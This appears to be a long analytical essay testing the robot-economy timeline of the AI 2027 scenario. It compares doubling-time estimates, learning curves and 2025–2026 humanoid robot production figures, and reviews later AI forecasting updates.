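The agreement in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four methods started at five months or two years, and reached one year only after their authors chose which corrections to make and how large to make them. Forethought's authors wrote after AI 2027 appeared, and may have found a result near one year easier to accept than one near three months or five years.

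Forethought's note didn't exist when AI 2027 was published, so the one-year figure can't have come from it. But AI 2027 refers readers to an earlier Forethought report that already contained a version of the second method, in which a $100,000 robot does work worth $250,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months. The report also gives an example in which automated factories copy themselves every two years and put three-quarters of their capacity into doing so, for a doubling time of about two and a half years. The scenario's one-year doubling time falls between these two figures.

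Binder's work isn't a fully independent check on Forethought's. Forethought thanks Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting the comparison of value added with capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note, for comments. The two are better treated as one line of research that became more thorough between 2025 and 2026.

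The estimates' data and methods are more independent of each other than the people who made them. AI 2027 used the floor area of one Chinese factory, while Forethought and Binder used American national accounts, so a mistake in one wouldn't carry over to the other. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also lists earlier estimates that assume full automation and agree with its own, including a 2001 study by the economist Robin Hanson that predates this discussion by more than two decades.

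## Growth after 2028: trade with the human economy and shorter doubling times

The zones in the race ending double faster than a self-sufficient robot economy would, because they can buy steel, machine tools and electricity from the human economy and strip its old equipment for parts. AI 2027 calls this effect "huge early on" in a footnote, but predicts that it will fade because a larger robot economy can make more of what it needs and eventually needs more than humans can supply.

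### How much the human economy could add

The authors don't estimate the size of the effect, but a simple model shows how it would fade. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an automated sector reinvests all its own output while the existing economy invests a share of GDP in it every year. If K is the sector's capital, g its growth rate without help and I the yearly investment from outside, then

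dK/dt = gK + I

so the sector grows at a rate of g + I/K. The outside investment matters a great deal while K is small and very little once K is large. In the long run the sector grows at the rate g, however much help it had.

For example, suppose the zones have $5 trillion of capital at the end of 2028, would double every 12 months by themselves, and receive goods worth another $5 trillion a year. (AI 2027 says only that Wall Street invests trillions.)

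| Growth of the zones' capital | Time taken |
|---|---|
| $5 trillion to $10 trillion | 5.9 months |
| $10 trillion to $20 trillion | 7.9 months |
| $20 trillion to $40 trillion | 9.5 months |
| $40 trillion to $80 trillion | 10.6 months |

With help on this scale, the zones would quadruple in 14 months, compared with 2.2-fold growth on their own. They would eventually be about 15 months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and would keep that lead, although their growth would not stay faster.

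The zones would have to offer something in return for imports. They could offer shares, or software, drug designs and advice, which an AI can produce using hardly any physical output. Paying for imports therefore need not slow construction much.

A shortage of machinery may limit the robot build-out more than a shortage of money. Binder expects investors in a build-out to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods in the short run. Idle factories would start up again, but the machine tools for making more robots are already in short supply. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while total production takes several years to double. Superintelligence might shorten these times, but the same shortages would limit what the zones can buy in 2028 and 2029.

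Forethought is more optimistic about this period. Robot makers can take over existing factories and need to build new ones only after outgrowing those. By then, better technology should have made new factories cheaper.

Mining might be the first area where the human economy can't supply enough. A commenter on Forethought's note cited average lead times of 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction, after more than a decade of exploration. At five times the speed, the 4.4 years would shrink to ten and a half months, so a mine that the zones began planning at the end of 2028 would open in late 2029. Forethought replied that slow mines don't limit the doubling time if builders start enough of them at once. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years, each three-year cycle has to deliver eight times as many mines as the one before. This seems right, but the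 AI would have to predict its needs years ahead and rely on human mines in the meantime.

### What 1.5 orders of magnitude means

AI 2027 summarizes the change as an acceleration of about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 7.6 months. At that rate the economy would triple every year.

A one-year doubling time would be an acceleration of 1.3 orders of magnitude, which is well within the range implied by "about". If the claim was rounded to the nearest half order of magnitude, it could refer to any doubling time between four and thirteen months. It is therefore compatible with the one-year figure, with or without trade.

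It is also unclear which economy is meant. If it is the whole world's, growth would speed up gradually as the zones became a larger part of it. If the zones made up a tenth of the world economy and doubled yearly while everything else grew by 3.5%, the total would grow by 13% a year, or by 52% if the zones made up half. World growth could speed up by 1.5 orders of magnitude only after the zones had become nearly the whole economy, which may explain the allowance of a few years.

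AI 2027 argues that a further rise in growth rates after superintelligence is plausible because they have already risen by several orders of magnitude over human history. That is a good reason to take large accelerations seriously, but it doesn't favour 1.5 orders of magnitude over one or three.

### From a million robots a month to a crowded ocean

The race ending gives two points to connect: a million new robots a month at the end of 2028, and zones and large parts of the ocean full by early 2030. If "early 2030" means the end of February, there are 14 months between them. With output doubling every T months, the number of robots that factories make in that time is

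1 million × (T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(14/T) − 1)

A doubling time of 12 months gives about 21.6 million robots, and one of 7.6 months gives about 28.3 million, so the choice makes little difference over such a short period. The robots that already existed at the end of 2028 would probably add a few million.

Neither total comes close to filling an ocean. Even the larger, 28 million robots, is less than a third of the number of cars and lorries the world makes in a year. If each robot took up a parking space of 12 square metres, they would cover 340 square kilometres, slightly more than Malta. By early 2030 output would be 2.2 to 3.6 million robots a month. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, the assembly plants would cover 28 to 45 square kilometres, which is less than the area of Manhattan.

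Most of a robot economy's mass would be mines, factories and power supply rather than robots. Covering 1% of the ocean with ordinary solar panels, at roughly 10 kg per square metre, would take 36 billion tonnes of panels. That is more than 600 times the mass of the 28 million robots, which would total 57 million tonnes even if each were as heavy as a car. A commenter on Forethought's note put the mass of everything humans have built at 1.1 trillion tonnes, and the panels would come to 3% of that.

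Even counting the panels and factories, the story's timing is too fast, because the doubling time already applies to the whole robot economy. That economy grows 2.2-fold in 14 months if it doubles yearly and 3.6-fold if it doubles every 7.6 months. To cover 1% of the ocean by early 2030, even at the faster rate, it would have to cover a million square kilometres at the end of 2028. That is about the area of Egypt, and nothing in the story's account of 2028 suggests a robot economy that large.

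A more realistic starting area might be 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon and some 800 times what the assembly plants need. Growing from there to 1% of the ocean in 14 months takes 8.5 doublings (a 361-fold increase), or one every seven weeks. The result isn't very sensitive to the assumptions. Starting at 100,000 square kilometres allows 12 weeks per doubling, while starting at 1,000 and filling a tenth of the ocean allows four. For comparison, Forethought notes that rats in good conditions double their numbers in about six weeks.

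Doubling every seven weeks is about 150 times faster than doubling every 20 years, an acceleration of 2.2 orders of magnitude instead of 1.5. The AI 2027 summary covers both endings but fits the slowdown ending much better, since robots there are only commonplace in 2029.

The race ending's later growth, which puts trillions of tons of planetary material in orbit by 2035, is easier to match. If the robot economy weighed a billion tonnes at the end of 2028 and handled three trillion by the end of 2034, it would have doubled about every six months on average. The scenario's description of early 2030 is harder to match. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have written "large parts of the ocean" for effect, or imagined floating equipment that takes up a lot of space for its weight. They may also have expected growth to speed up sharply during 2029.

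### Learning curves

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. If a robot economy can build a copy of itself with half the effort, it can grow twice as fast. Manufacturers' unit costs usually fall by a constant percentage each time their cumulative production doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve or Wright's law.

Forethought found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so it collected figures for other industries. Production has to double 1 to 2.5 times to halve costs in hardware, 2 to 10 times in energy, 1 to 10 times in chemicals and 3 times in the economy as a whole. The investment firm ARK Invest gives a figure of one doubling for robots but doesn't provide its data. Forethought concluded that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled.

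Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, is the outlier at only 0.2 doublings. This figure and the one for the whole economy come from a study that measured cumulative research spending instead of units produced. Applying them to robots assumes that research doubles whenever the robot population does. Forethought considers this roughly reasonable, since more robots would provide more data and more chances to experiment.

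Learning curves make growth faster than exponential. If costs halve after n doublings and T0 is the doubling time at the start, the time it takes to grow by a factor of F is

t = (n × T0 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − F^(−1/n))

On this basis, the table gives the doubling time the zones would need at the end of 2028 to grow 361-fold in 14 months, as in the Lebanon example.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Doubling time needed at the end of 2028 | Doubling time by early 2030 |
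|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 months | 20 hours |
| 2 | 5.1 months | 8 days |
| 3 | 3.8 months | 16 days |
| 5 | 2.8 months | 26 days |
| No learning | 7 weeks | 7 weeks |

The first row starts from a believable figure, since AI 2027 has the zones doubling in somewhat less than a year, but it ends with an economy that doubles in under a day. If doubling times could never fall below four weeks, the zones would need to start with a doubling time of about seven months, close to the 7.6 months in the authors' summary. The crowded ocean of early 2030 is therefore possible, but only if the whole robot economy improves at the rate ARK gives for robots.

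That is unlikely, because robots are only part of what a robot economy has to copy. If they made up a tenth of its capital and their cost halved while everything else stayed the same, a 12-month doubling time would fall to 11.4 months. Power plants and chemical works matter more, and they have historically improved more slowly. Forethought acknowledges that a type of capital with a poor learning curve could slow the growth of the rest.

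Other savings don't depend on experience. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes in its third part that a mining company without human workers doesn't need offices, driver's cabs, payroll systems or staff lunches. Leaving these out makes every copy of the economy cheaper, but this cost reduction can only be made once.

Forethought used biology to estimate where the acceleration would stop. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, so it took a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper bound on speed. A commenter objected that evolution is unlikely to have found the fastest possible design, just as the cheetah doesn't set the top speed for machines. Forethought agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but said the real limit could also be slower, because a fruit fly can't rebuild an industrial economy.

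### Would superintelligence learn faster?

On 26 June 2025, Forethought also posted its note on the LessWrong forum, where Kokotajlo questioned the use of human learning curves. He argued that superintelligences should learn faster, need fewer experiments and depend less on hands-on experience. He expected them to need fewer doublings of production to halve costs, which means a steeper curve.

Forethought's reply accepted that superintelligence would learn faster but not that the learning curve would be steeper. If a superintelligence learns ten times as much from each robot it builds, it gets one large gain when it takes over from humans, and after that costs fall by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production as before. If humans would reach a one-month doubling time with 100 billion robots, superintelligence would reach it with 10 billion.

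The table compares the two views for an economy that starts with a 12-month doubling time and needs three doublings of experience to halve costs. A tenfold increase in experience is 3.3 doublings, which cuts costs by a factor of 2.2. The last column assumes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs only 1.5 doublings to halve costs.

| Doublings so far | Human learning curve | One-time gain | Steeper curve |
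|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 5.6 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 9.5 months | 4.4 months | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 2.8 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 3 months | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 17 days | 4 days |

The steeper curve eventually produces a larger economy, but the one-time gain matters more for the first three doublings. After 14 months, the economy would be about 14 times its original size with the one-time gain and 3 times with the steeper curve. On these numbers, Forethought's view would do more than Kokotajlo's to explain why so much happens in 2029.

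Kokotajlo tested Forethought's view with a thought experiment about ten-year-olds whose wealthy parents pay them to make robots. If intelligence only shifts the curve, the children should need ten times the practice, so their robots at a million a year would be as good and as cheap as Tesla's at 100,000 a year. This is hard to believe, and Forethought conceded in its reply that the children would probably stop improving much earlier, or never make a working robot at all. It suggested that human engineers might also reach a plateau that superintelligence could pass, with both following the same curve until then.

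Forethought's main objection to a permanently steeper curve was that a superintelligence that began by learning ten times as much per robot as humans would end up learning over a thousand times as much, for no obvious reason. Kokotajlo answered that the advantage does grow this way when humans plateau, because people who have stopped improving learn nothing more however many units they make. Until logging was mechanised, firewood cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, even as production grew enormously. Modern engineers can also build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, where an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures.

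By the end the two sides had moved closer together. Forethought allowed that superintelligence might discover better ways to organise research, much as humans discovered the scientific method, and so learn 10,000 times as much as humans from the same experience. If that gain arrived gradually, it would look like a steeper curve. Neither side had data to settle the matter. Kokotajlo made the testable prediction that car companies would have different learning curves, but Forethought also expected temporary differences between companies, so only a very long production record could separate the two views.

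Kokotajlo thought Forethought's overall picture was similar to AI 2027's but "maybe, 2x − 4x slower". Forethought replied that the two views didn't seem too far apart, but did not confirm the number. Kokotajlo also asked for dates on Forethought's graph of the industrial explosion, which has none.

The scenario and Forethought's note both put the first doubling time at around a year, so the starting point can't explain the gap. The gap probably comes partly from different assumptions about how capable the AI is. Forethought's note assumes plentiful AI labour at the level of top human experts but no higher, while the AI in the race ending is far beyond them. If everything after the end of 2028 went two to four times slower, the 14 months would become 28 to 56, and the events of early 2030 would happen between spring 2031 and late summer 2033.

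## The robot industry of 2025 and 2026 against the scenario's starting conditions

The growth in AI 2027 starts from a robot industry that humans have already built. By 2027 in the scenario, several technology companies, such as Tesla, have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make more. The fleets matter mainly for their data. A designer with records from thousands of working robots can see how joints wear, how grips slip and what goes wrong in ordinary buildings, and so needs fewer experiments. That saves time in February 2028, when AI starts designing new robots and the schedule is tightest.

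As of December 2026, companies have at most thirteen months left to build these fleets.

### How many robots the world makes

Epoch AI estimated world output in 2025 for five kinds of robot, and how quickly each had been growing since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Average per month | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 2.75 million | 3.5 years |
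| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 47,500 | 8 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 6,750 | 10 months |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |

Together these come to about 4.1 million robots a month, four times the scenario's target. But almost 99% of them are wheeled robots or drones, most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and only one robot in 3,100 is a humanoid.

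The 4.1 million total is far too generous a match for the scenario's million because it includes vacuum cleaners, which can't help build a factory. Counting only humanoids is too strict because the scenario defines robots broadly. Arms, four-legged robots and humanoids together came to about 56,000 a month in 2025, which is probably the closest of these totals to the scenario's factory and construction robots.

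Humanoids have the fastest growth in the table, but Epoch AI trusts that trend the least. A company can go from 300 robots a year to 600 by adding a few workbenches, while doubling from half a million takes new factories and suppliers. In addition, most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since few humanoids can do much useful work, and that demand could disappear. Four-legged robots are a more reliable guide. Customers use them for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese makers, which have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%, sell basic models for about $1,600.

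One reason to take the humanoid trend seriously is that manufacturers have hardly begun to automate their production lines or organise their suppliers, because they haven't sold enough robots to need to. If the robots become more useful, doing both could keep output growing quickly from a larger base.

### Humanoid output in 2026

The exact number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a different Chinese industry body later published a count of more than 40,000.

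Differences in definition may explain part of the gap. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, left wheeled models and other humanoid-like robots out of its announced production total. An industry body that included such machines would get a higher number.

Counterpoint's figure fits Epoch AI's trend almost exactly. If output doubles every six months and came to 16,000 in 2025, companies made about 5,300 humanoids in the first half of that year and 10,700 in the second. They should then have made 21,300 in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint also found that shipments had risen by nearly 300% in a year, which is nearly a fourfold increase, or about two doublings. The trend may be anomalous, but it has continued for at least another half-year.

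Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by 12 August 2026, including 6,500 in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). It therefore made at most 11,500 in the first seven and a half months of 2026, or around 1,550 a month. Unitree and another Chinese company, AgiBot, hold about three-quarters of the world market. That share of Counterpoint's total would be 16,500 robots in six months, so AgiBot probably shipped at least 5,000.

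Revenue has grown much more slowly than shipments. DIGITIMES's *Unitree sees 1H26 revenue rise over 35% on humanoid robot demand* (2026) reports that Unitree expected revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan ($156 million) in the first half of 2026, 36% to 45% more than a year earlier, while humanoid shipments worldwide quadrupled. Comparing the two growth rates is imprecise because Unitree also sells four-legged robots, but the gap suggests that cheap models account for much of the growth in shipments. Unitree is also small next to Tesla, which takes in about as much every twelve hours as Unitree expected for the half-year.

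Almost all of these robots are Chinese. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) and 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) both put China's share of first-half shipments at about 97%. Companies elsewhere, including the American makers Figure and Agility, therefore shipped a combined total of roughly 600 to 1,200 robots in those six months, depending on which world total is right.

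In AI 2027, OpenBrain, an American company, leads in AI and draws on robot fleets like Tesla's. If the actual fleets are instead in China in 2028, the best robot data will be there too, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival would have an easier start than OpenBrain.

### Tesla's output and Tesla's targets

OpenBrain's supply of robot data would therefore depend heavily on Tesla, which has published very little about its humanoid, Optimus. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed the Optimus lines in California and Texas as under construction and left their capacity blank. In October, the company changed the Californian line's status to "early ramp" and announced its first humanoids of mass-production quality. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, pointed out that Tesla still gave no capacity, output or order figures.

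The best available figure is several hundred robots a week in August 2026, which Lambert cites from the news site The Information. In July, Tesla was still installing the line and expected production to start "soon", so the August robots may have come from small-batch work or a half-finished line. They also weren't the version Tesla means to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests.

Several hundred a week is about 2% of the rate Tesla designed the line for. Agility's factory is similarly far below its target. Most of the impressive numbers in the humanoid industry are targets like these. In April, Elon Musk called the Optimus production rate for 2026 "literally impossible to predict" because the robot has 10,000 unique parts and an entirely new production line, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

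Musk told investors in October that Tesla would start delivering Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027, beginning with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he said the company aimed to make a useful Optimus at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If Tesla keeps to this schedule, its robots will start working at other companies a few months before the scenario's OpenBrain starts buying car factories.

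### Will there be large fleets by the end of 2027?

The robot industry will probably meet the scenario's starting conditions in number of robots. If humanoid shipments keep doubling every six months from Counterpoint's figure, companies will have shipped about 350,000 by the end of 2027. If the doubling time lengthens to nine months, the total will be closer to 220,000. Tesla alone would make 52,000 robots in 2027 if it made 1,000 a week all year, and about 330,000 if output grew at a constant percentage rate from 1,000 to 20,000 a week over the year. Almost everything would have to go right for Tesla to reach the higher figure, since Musk expects that growth to take at least a year from October 2026.

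AI 2027 doesn't define "large". If the threshold is 10,000 robots per company, Unitree has already passed it and Tesla should pass it in 2027. If it is 100,000, it is possible that no company will reach it in time.

It is more doubtful whether the robots are supplying useful data. Those that universities buy for research or that shops put in their windows produce little data on useful work, and their makers may never see what they record. Tesla has no robot fleet gathering data the way its cars do, as Lambert reported in October. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy.

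Tesla had 1.48 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software in mid-2026, about 74 times the upper figure for the Academy. But if each Academy robot practised for 20 hours a day and each subscriber drove for one, the cars would collect less than four times as many hours as the robots. The robots will all be doing chosen exercises in one company's buildings, though, while the cars encounter whatever happens on the road.

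The scenario's wording requires only that the flow of robot data be much bigger than ever before, a low bar that an industry growing fourfold annually will meet almost every year. It is harder to determine whether the data is good enough to replace experiments, and the number of robots doesn't measure that.

### What robots can do at the end of 2026

In the slowdown ending, new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most movements by May 2028. The robots of late 2026, about seventeen months earlier, seem far from that level.

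廖 reported that humanoids sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, and Tao and Zhang described another humanoid there demonstrating a power facility inspection. Both jobs are useful, but a conference stand is far more predictable than a working factory, and a demonstration doesn't show how often a robot fails.

Lambert reported in September that Tesla's Optimus robots work in its factories only under supervision in tightly controlled areas, on tasks that engineers have programmed one by one, and that they can't yet generalise to new tasks. Musk has complained that many companies' humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines. In October he promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance, to come within a month or two.

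Accounts from China conflict on whether robots are past the trial stage. The industry report that gave the figure of 40,000 shipments describes a move beyond small trials into routine deployment. In the same week, 廖 wrote that manufacturers were putting robots to work on trial factory lines. 廖's account seems more likely, because it fits Epoch AI's view that most humanoids can't yet do much productive work.

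Hands are the biggest hardware problem. Musk wants fingers soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use, but robot fingers don't heal as human skin does. Tesla's engineers are also trying to keep robots from wearing out after a month of work.

None of this rules out robots with human dexterity by May 2028, because AI 2027 relies on AIs, not human engineers, to achieve it. Its AIs make "decades of design progress" in the first months of that year. Even so, the new hands might not be durable, and a hand designed in February can't have been tested for a year by May. Engineers can speed up a wear test by using higher loads, or run many hands at once to find the weak ones early, but some kinds of damage take time to appear. The Pentagon, or a factory owner who needs robots quickly, might still accept hands that need replacing every few weeks.

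### Doublings left before a million a month

The number of doublings between present output and the scenario's target is

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ present monthly output)

The last column of the table shows how long these doublings would take if output kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found for 2022 to 2025. The time is counted from the middle of the period in the first column.

| What counts as a robot | Output per month | Doublings needed | Time at the recent growth rate |
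|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds (2025) | 4.1 million | None | – |
| Drones only (2025) | 1.3 million | None | – |
| Arms, four-legged robots and humanoids (2025) | 56,000 | 4.2 | 4.5 years |
| Robotic arms only (2025) | 47,500 | 4.4 | 36 years |
| Four-legged robots only (2025) | 6,750 | 7.2 | 6 years |
| Humanoids, highest count (first half of 2026) | 6,900 | 7.2 | 3.6 years |
| Humanoids, Counterpoint's count (first half of 2026) | 3,700 | 8.1 | 4 years |

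Robotic arms need just over half as many doublings as humanoids, but would take nine times as long because the industry is mature. Its growth could speed up again, as it did in the 2010s when Chinese manufacturing expanded. On present trends, however, humanoids would provide most of the growth in factory robots, although they are now the smallest group.

The table omits driverless vehicles, which could change the result considerably. Tesla has begun making the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, and lists capacity for more than 125,000 a year. That exceeds even the highest count of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, converted to an annual rate. Actual Cybercab output was much lower, since Tesla made only 8,822 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the second quarter.

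Tesla's ordinary cars may matter more. By July 2026 the company was running taxis without a human supervisor in six cities in Texas and Florida, evidently using ordinary models, because the Cybercab hadn't yet joined the service. Tesla makes about 150,000 cars a month. If all of them could drive themselves, they would count as robots by the scenario's definition, and Tesla alone would be 2.7 doublings from a million a month. Better software and regulators' permission could make that happen without converting any factories, but the cars wouldn't help build new factories.

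For humanoids alone, the scenario's dates are very demanding. Output would have to double every 3.3 months from spring 2026 to reach a million a month by the end of June 2028, or every 4.1 months to reach it by the end of that year. But the scenario doesn't assume steady growth. If humanoid output keeps doubling every six months until February 2028, when OpenBrain starts buying car plants, it will be about 47,000 a month, slightly more than today's supply of precision gears allows. It would then have to double every 34 days to reach a million a month by the end of June. In the race ending, if output kept doubling every six months until the middle of 2028, it would have to double about every 51 days for the rest of the year to reach a million a month.

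A million robots a month is a much easier target if they don't all have to be humanoids. If only a tenth were, the world would need to make 100,000 humanoids a month, which is 4.8 doublings from Counterpoint's count. At the present rate of growth, production would reach that level around August 2028 without help from superintelligence, though nearly all of those humanoids would be Chinese.

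## Later forecasts of the start date and the pace

The 2028 robot dates in AI 2027 depend on superintelligence arriving in December 2027 in one ending and April 2028 in the other. Since the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project has revised its AI forecasts several times, first to later dates and then, during 2026, to much earlier ones. These updates mostly cover milestones that come before superintelligence, so applying them to the robot dates takes an extra step.

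### What the new dates imply for robots

From December 2025, the project's main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland describes the scenario's superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027, as similar but somewhat stronger. In the race ending, superintelligence follows nine months after the superhuman coder, and factories reach a million robots a month about a year later.

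The table adds 21 months to each Automated Coder forecast. The April 2025 medians were for AGI, so that row moves the robot date by one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. The newest forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, which the scenario places in August 2027, 16 months before robot production reaches a million a month.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's date | A million robots a month | Lifland's date | A million robots a month |
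|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (AGI) | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2031 | End of 2032 |
| December 2025 (Automated Coder) | Late 2029 | Summer 2031 | Early 2032 | Late 2033 |
| April 2026 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2030 | Spring 2032 |
| August 2026 (Automated Coder) | November 2027 | August 2029 | January 2030 | October 2031 |
| November 2026 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 | May 2028 to April 2029 | 2027 | May 2028 to April 2029 |

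In the slowdown ending, which has its million a month by mid-2028, each date would be about six months earlier.

The late dates forecast in December 2025 came from a new model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Newspapers reported the change, and the AI Futures Project complained in January that articles in The Guardian and elsewhere contained substantial errors.

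The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought both medians forward by about a year and a half. New models could complete longer coding tasks than the team had expected, and Kokotajlo now thought the length of these tasks was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. According to the AI Futures Project, he also lowered his requirements for an Automated Coder because one of the new models, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much. In August the team added two more forecasting methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

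Kokotajlo's implied robot date moved two years closer in eight months, but none of the reasons given were about robots. The gap between AI and robots is unchanged from the April 2025 scenario.

Adding a fixed gap to a median also hides how uncertain these forecasts are. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder runs from June 2027 to October 2070, which implies that production would reach a million robots a month between March 2029 and July 2072. Kokotajlo's interval is far narrower and implies that production would reach that rate between October 2028 and January 2032. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time in this update, had a median of January 2029, which implies reaching that rate in October 2030.

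### The authors' grades for their own scenario

A simpler way to revise the dates is to compare actual progress with the scenario's predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would reach full coding automation in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. Production would then reach a million robots a month in mid-2030.

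They raised the estimate to about 75% of the scenario's pace in July. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 75% of the pace, that would take about 43 months, which puts superintelligence around November 2028 and production of a million robots a month a year later. If construction also ran at 75% of the scenario's speed, production would not reach that rate until spring 2030.

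Most of the predictions the team has graded concern AI itself, such as computing power and how much AI speeds up research, but one of the misses matters for the robots. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The AI Futures Project wrote in August that this seemed not to have happened. The special economic zones of 2028 depend on two governments each fearing that the other will build a robot army first. Without that fear, they might be much slower to waive the red tape.

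### The update of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the team moved its dates again, by more than before, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update responded to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. The team inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

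On this measure, reality is five months ahead of AI 2027. If the whole scenario ran five months early, factories in the race ending would reach a million robots a month at the end of July 2028.

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached this by several routes, most of which land within a year of the scenario's August 2027:

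- Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration. A million robots a month would follow in June 2028.
- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty, and therefore robots around the turn of 2029.
- Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and robots in autumn 2029.

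They also cite a toy model by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's note on the industrial explosion. It predicts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone are enough to make AI progress feed on itself. A year from November 2026 is almost exactly the race ending's date.

The team currently gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Safer-3 is roughly that kind of AI, since it is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts buying car factories on Safer-3's advice in February 2028, so the forecast implies a roughly even chance that AI this capable will exist in time.

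Others think the team moved too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but noted that they cover only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually doubt the next step, because AI may need data from other fields, where it is slow to collect. Robotics looks like a clear example. An AI can test a new training method inside a datacentre, but to get data on a robot hand dropping a cup, it has to wait for the hand to drop one.

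The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction. His *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warned against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reported that Dwarkesh Patel, who expressed doubts about fast hardware development when he interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander, now expects superintelligence by 2030. If the gap between superintelligence and a million robots a month were the same as in the race ending, production would reach that rate by about 2031.

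### Could the build-out fall behind the AI?

Keeping the gap fixed assumes that the physical work stays on schedule, however early the AI arrives. For that to happen, investors would have to keep funding datacentres until AI earns enough to justify them, power grids and chip plants would have to keep pace with demand, and robots would have to work reliably for long stretches in places their designers never saw. Even a seemingly routine job like folding sheet metal is hard to automate well, and a factory has hundreds of such jobs.

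A defender of the schedule can reply that these conditions are linked. Companies that are close to automating all of AI research will probably earn enough to keep investors interested, and their AI will probably be able to solve many of the problems in robotics too. On this view, the bottlenecks slow growth but don't stop it.

The reply is reasonable about money but weaker about robots, because AI research and robotics have not advanced at the same pace so far. In autumn 2026 AI research seemed to be ahead of the scenario, while Tesla's robots could still do only jobs that engineers had programmed one by one. If AI research speeds up first and robotics catches up later, an earlier superintelligence would start with a younger robot industry, and the gap would grow. Moving the start from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, for example, would give humanoid makers one year less to expand, enough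 time for output to double twice at their recent rate.

Automated factories may also speed up AI progress. Lifland expects a faster climb to superintelligence than the team's model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Halstead thinks including hardware would make a climb of more than five years quite unlikely. These effects could bring superintelligence forward in slower scenarios, where there is time to build chip plants, but would hardly affect a scenario in which it arrives next year.

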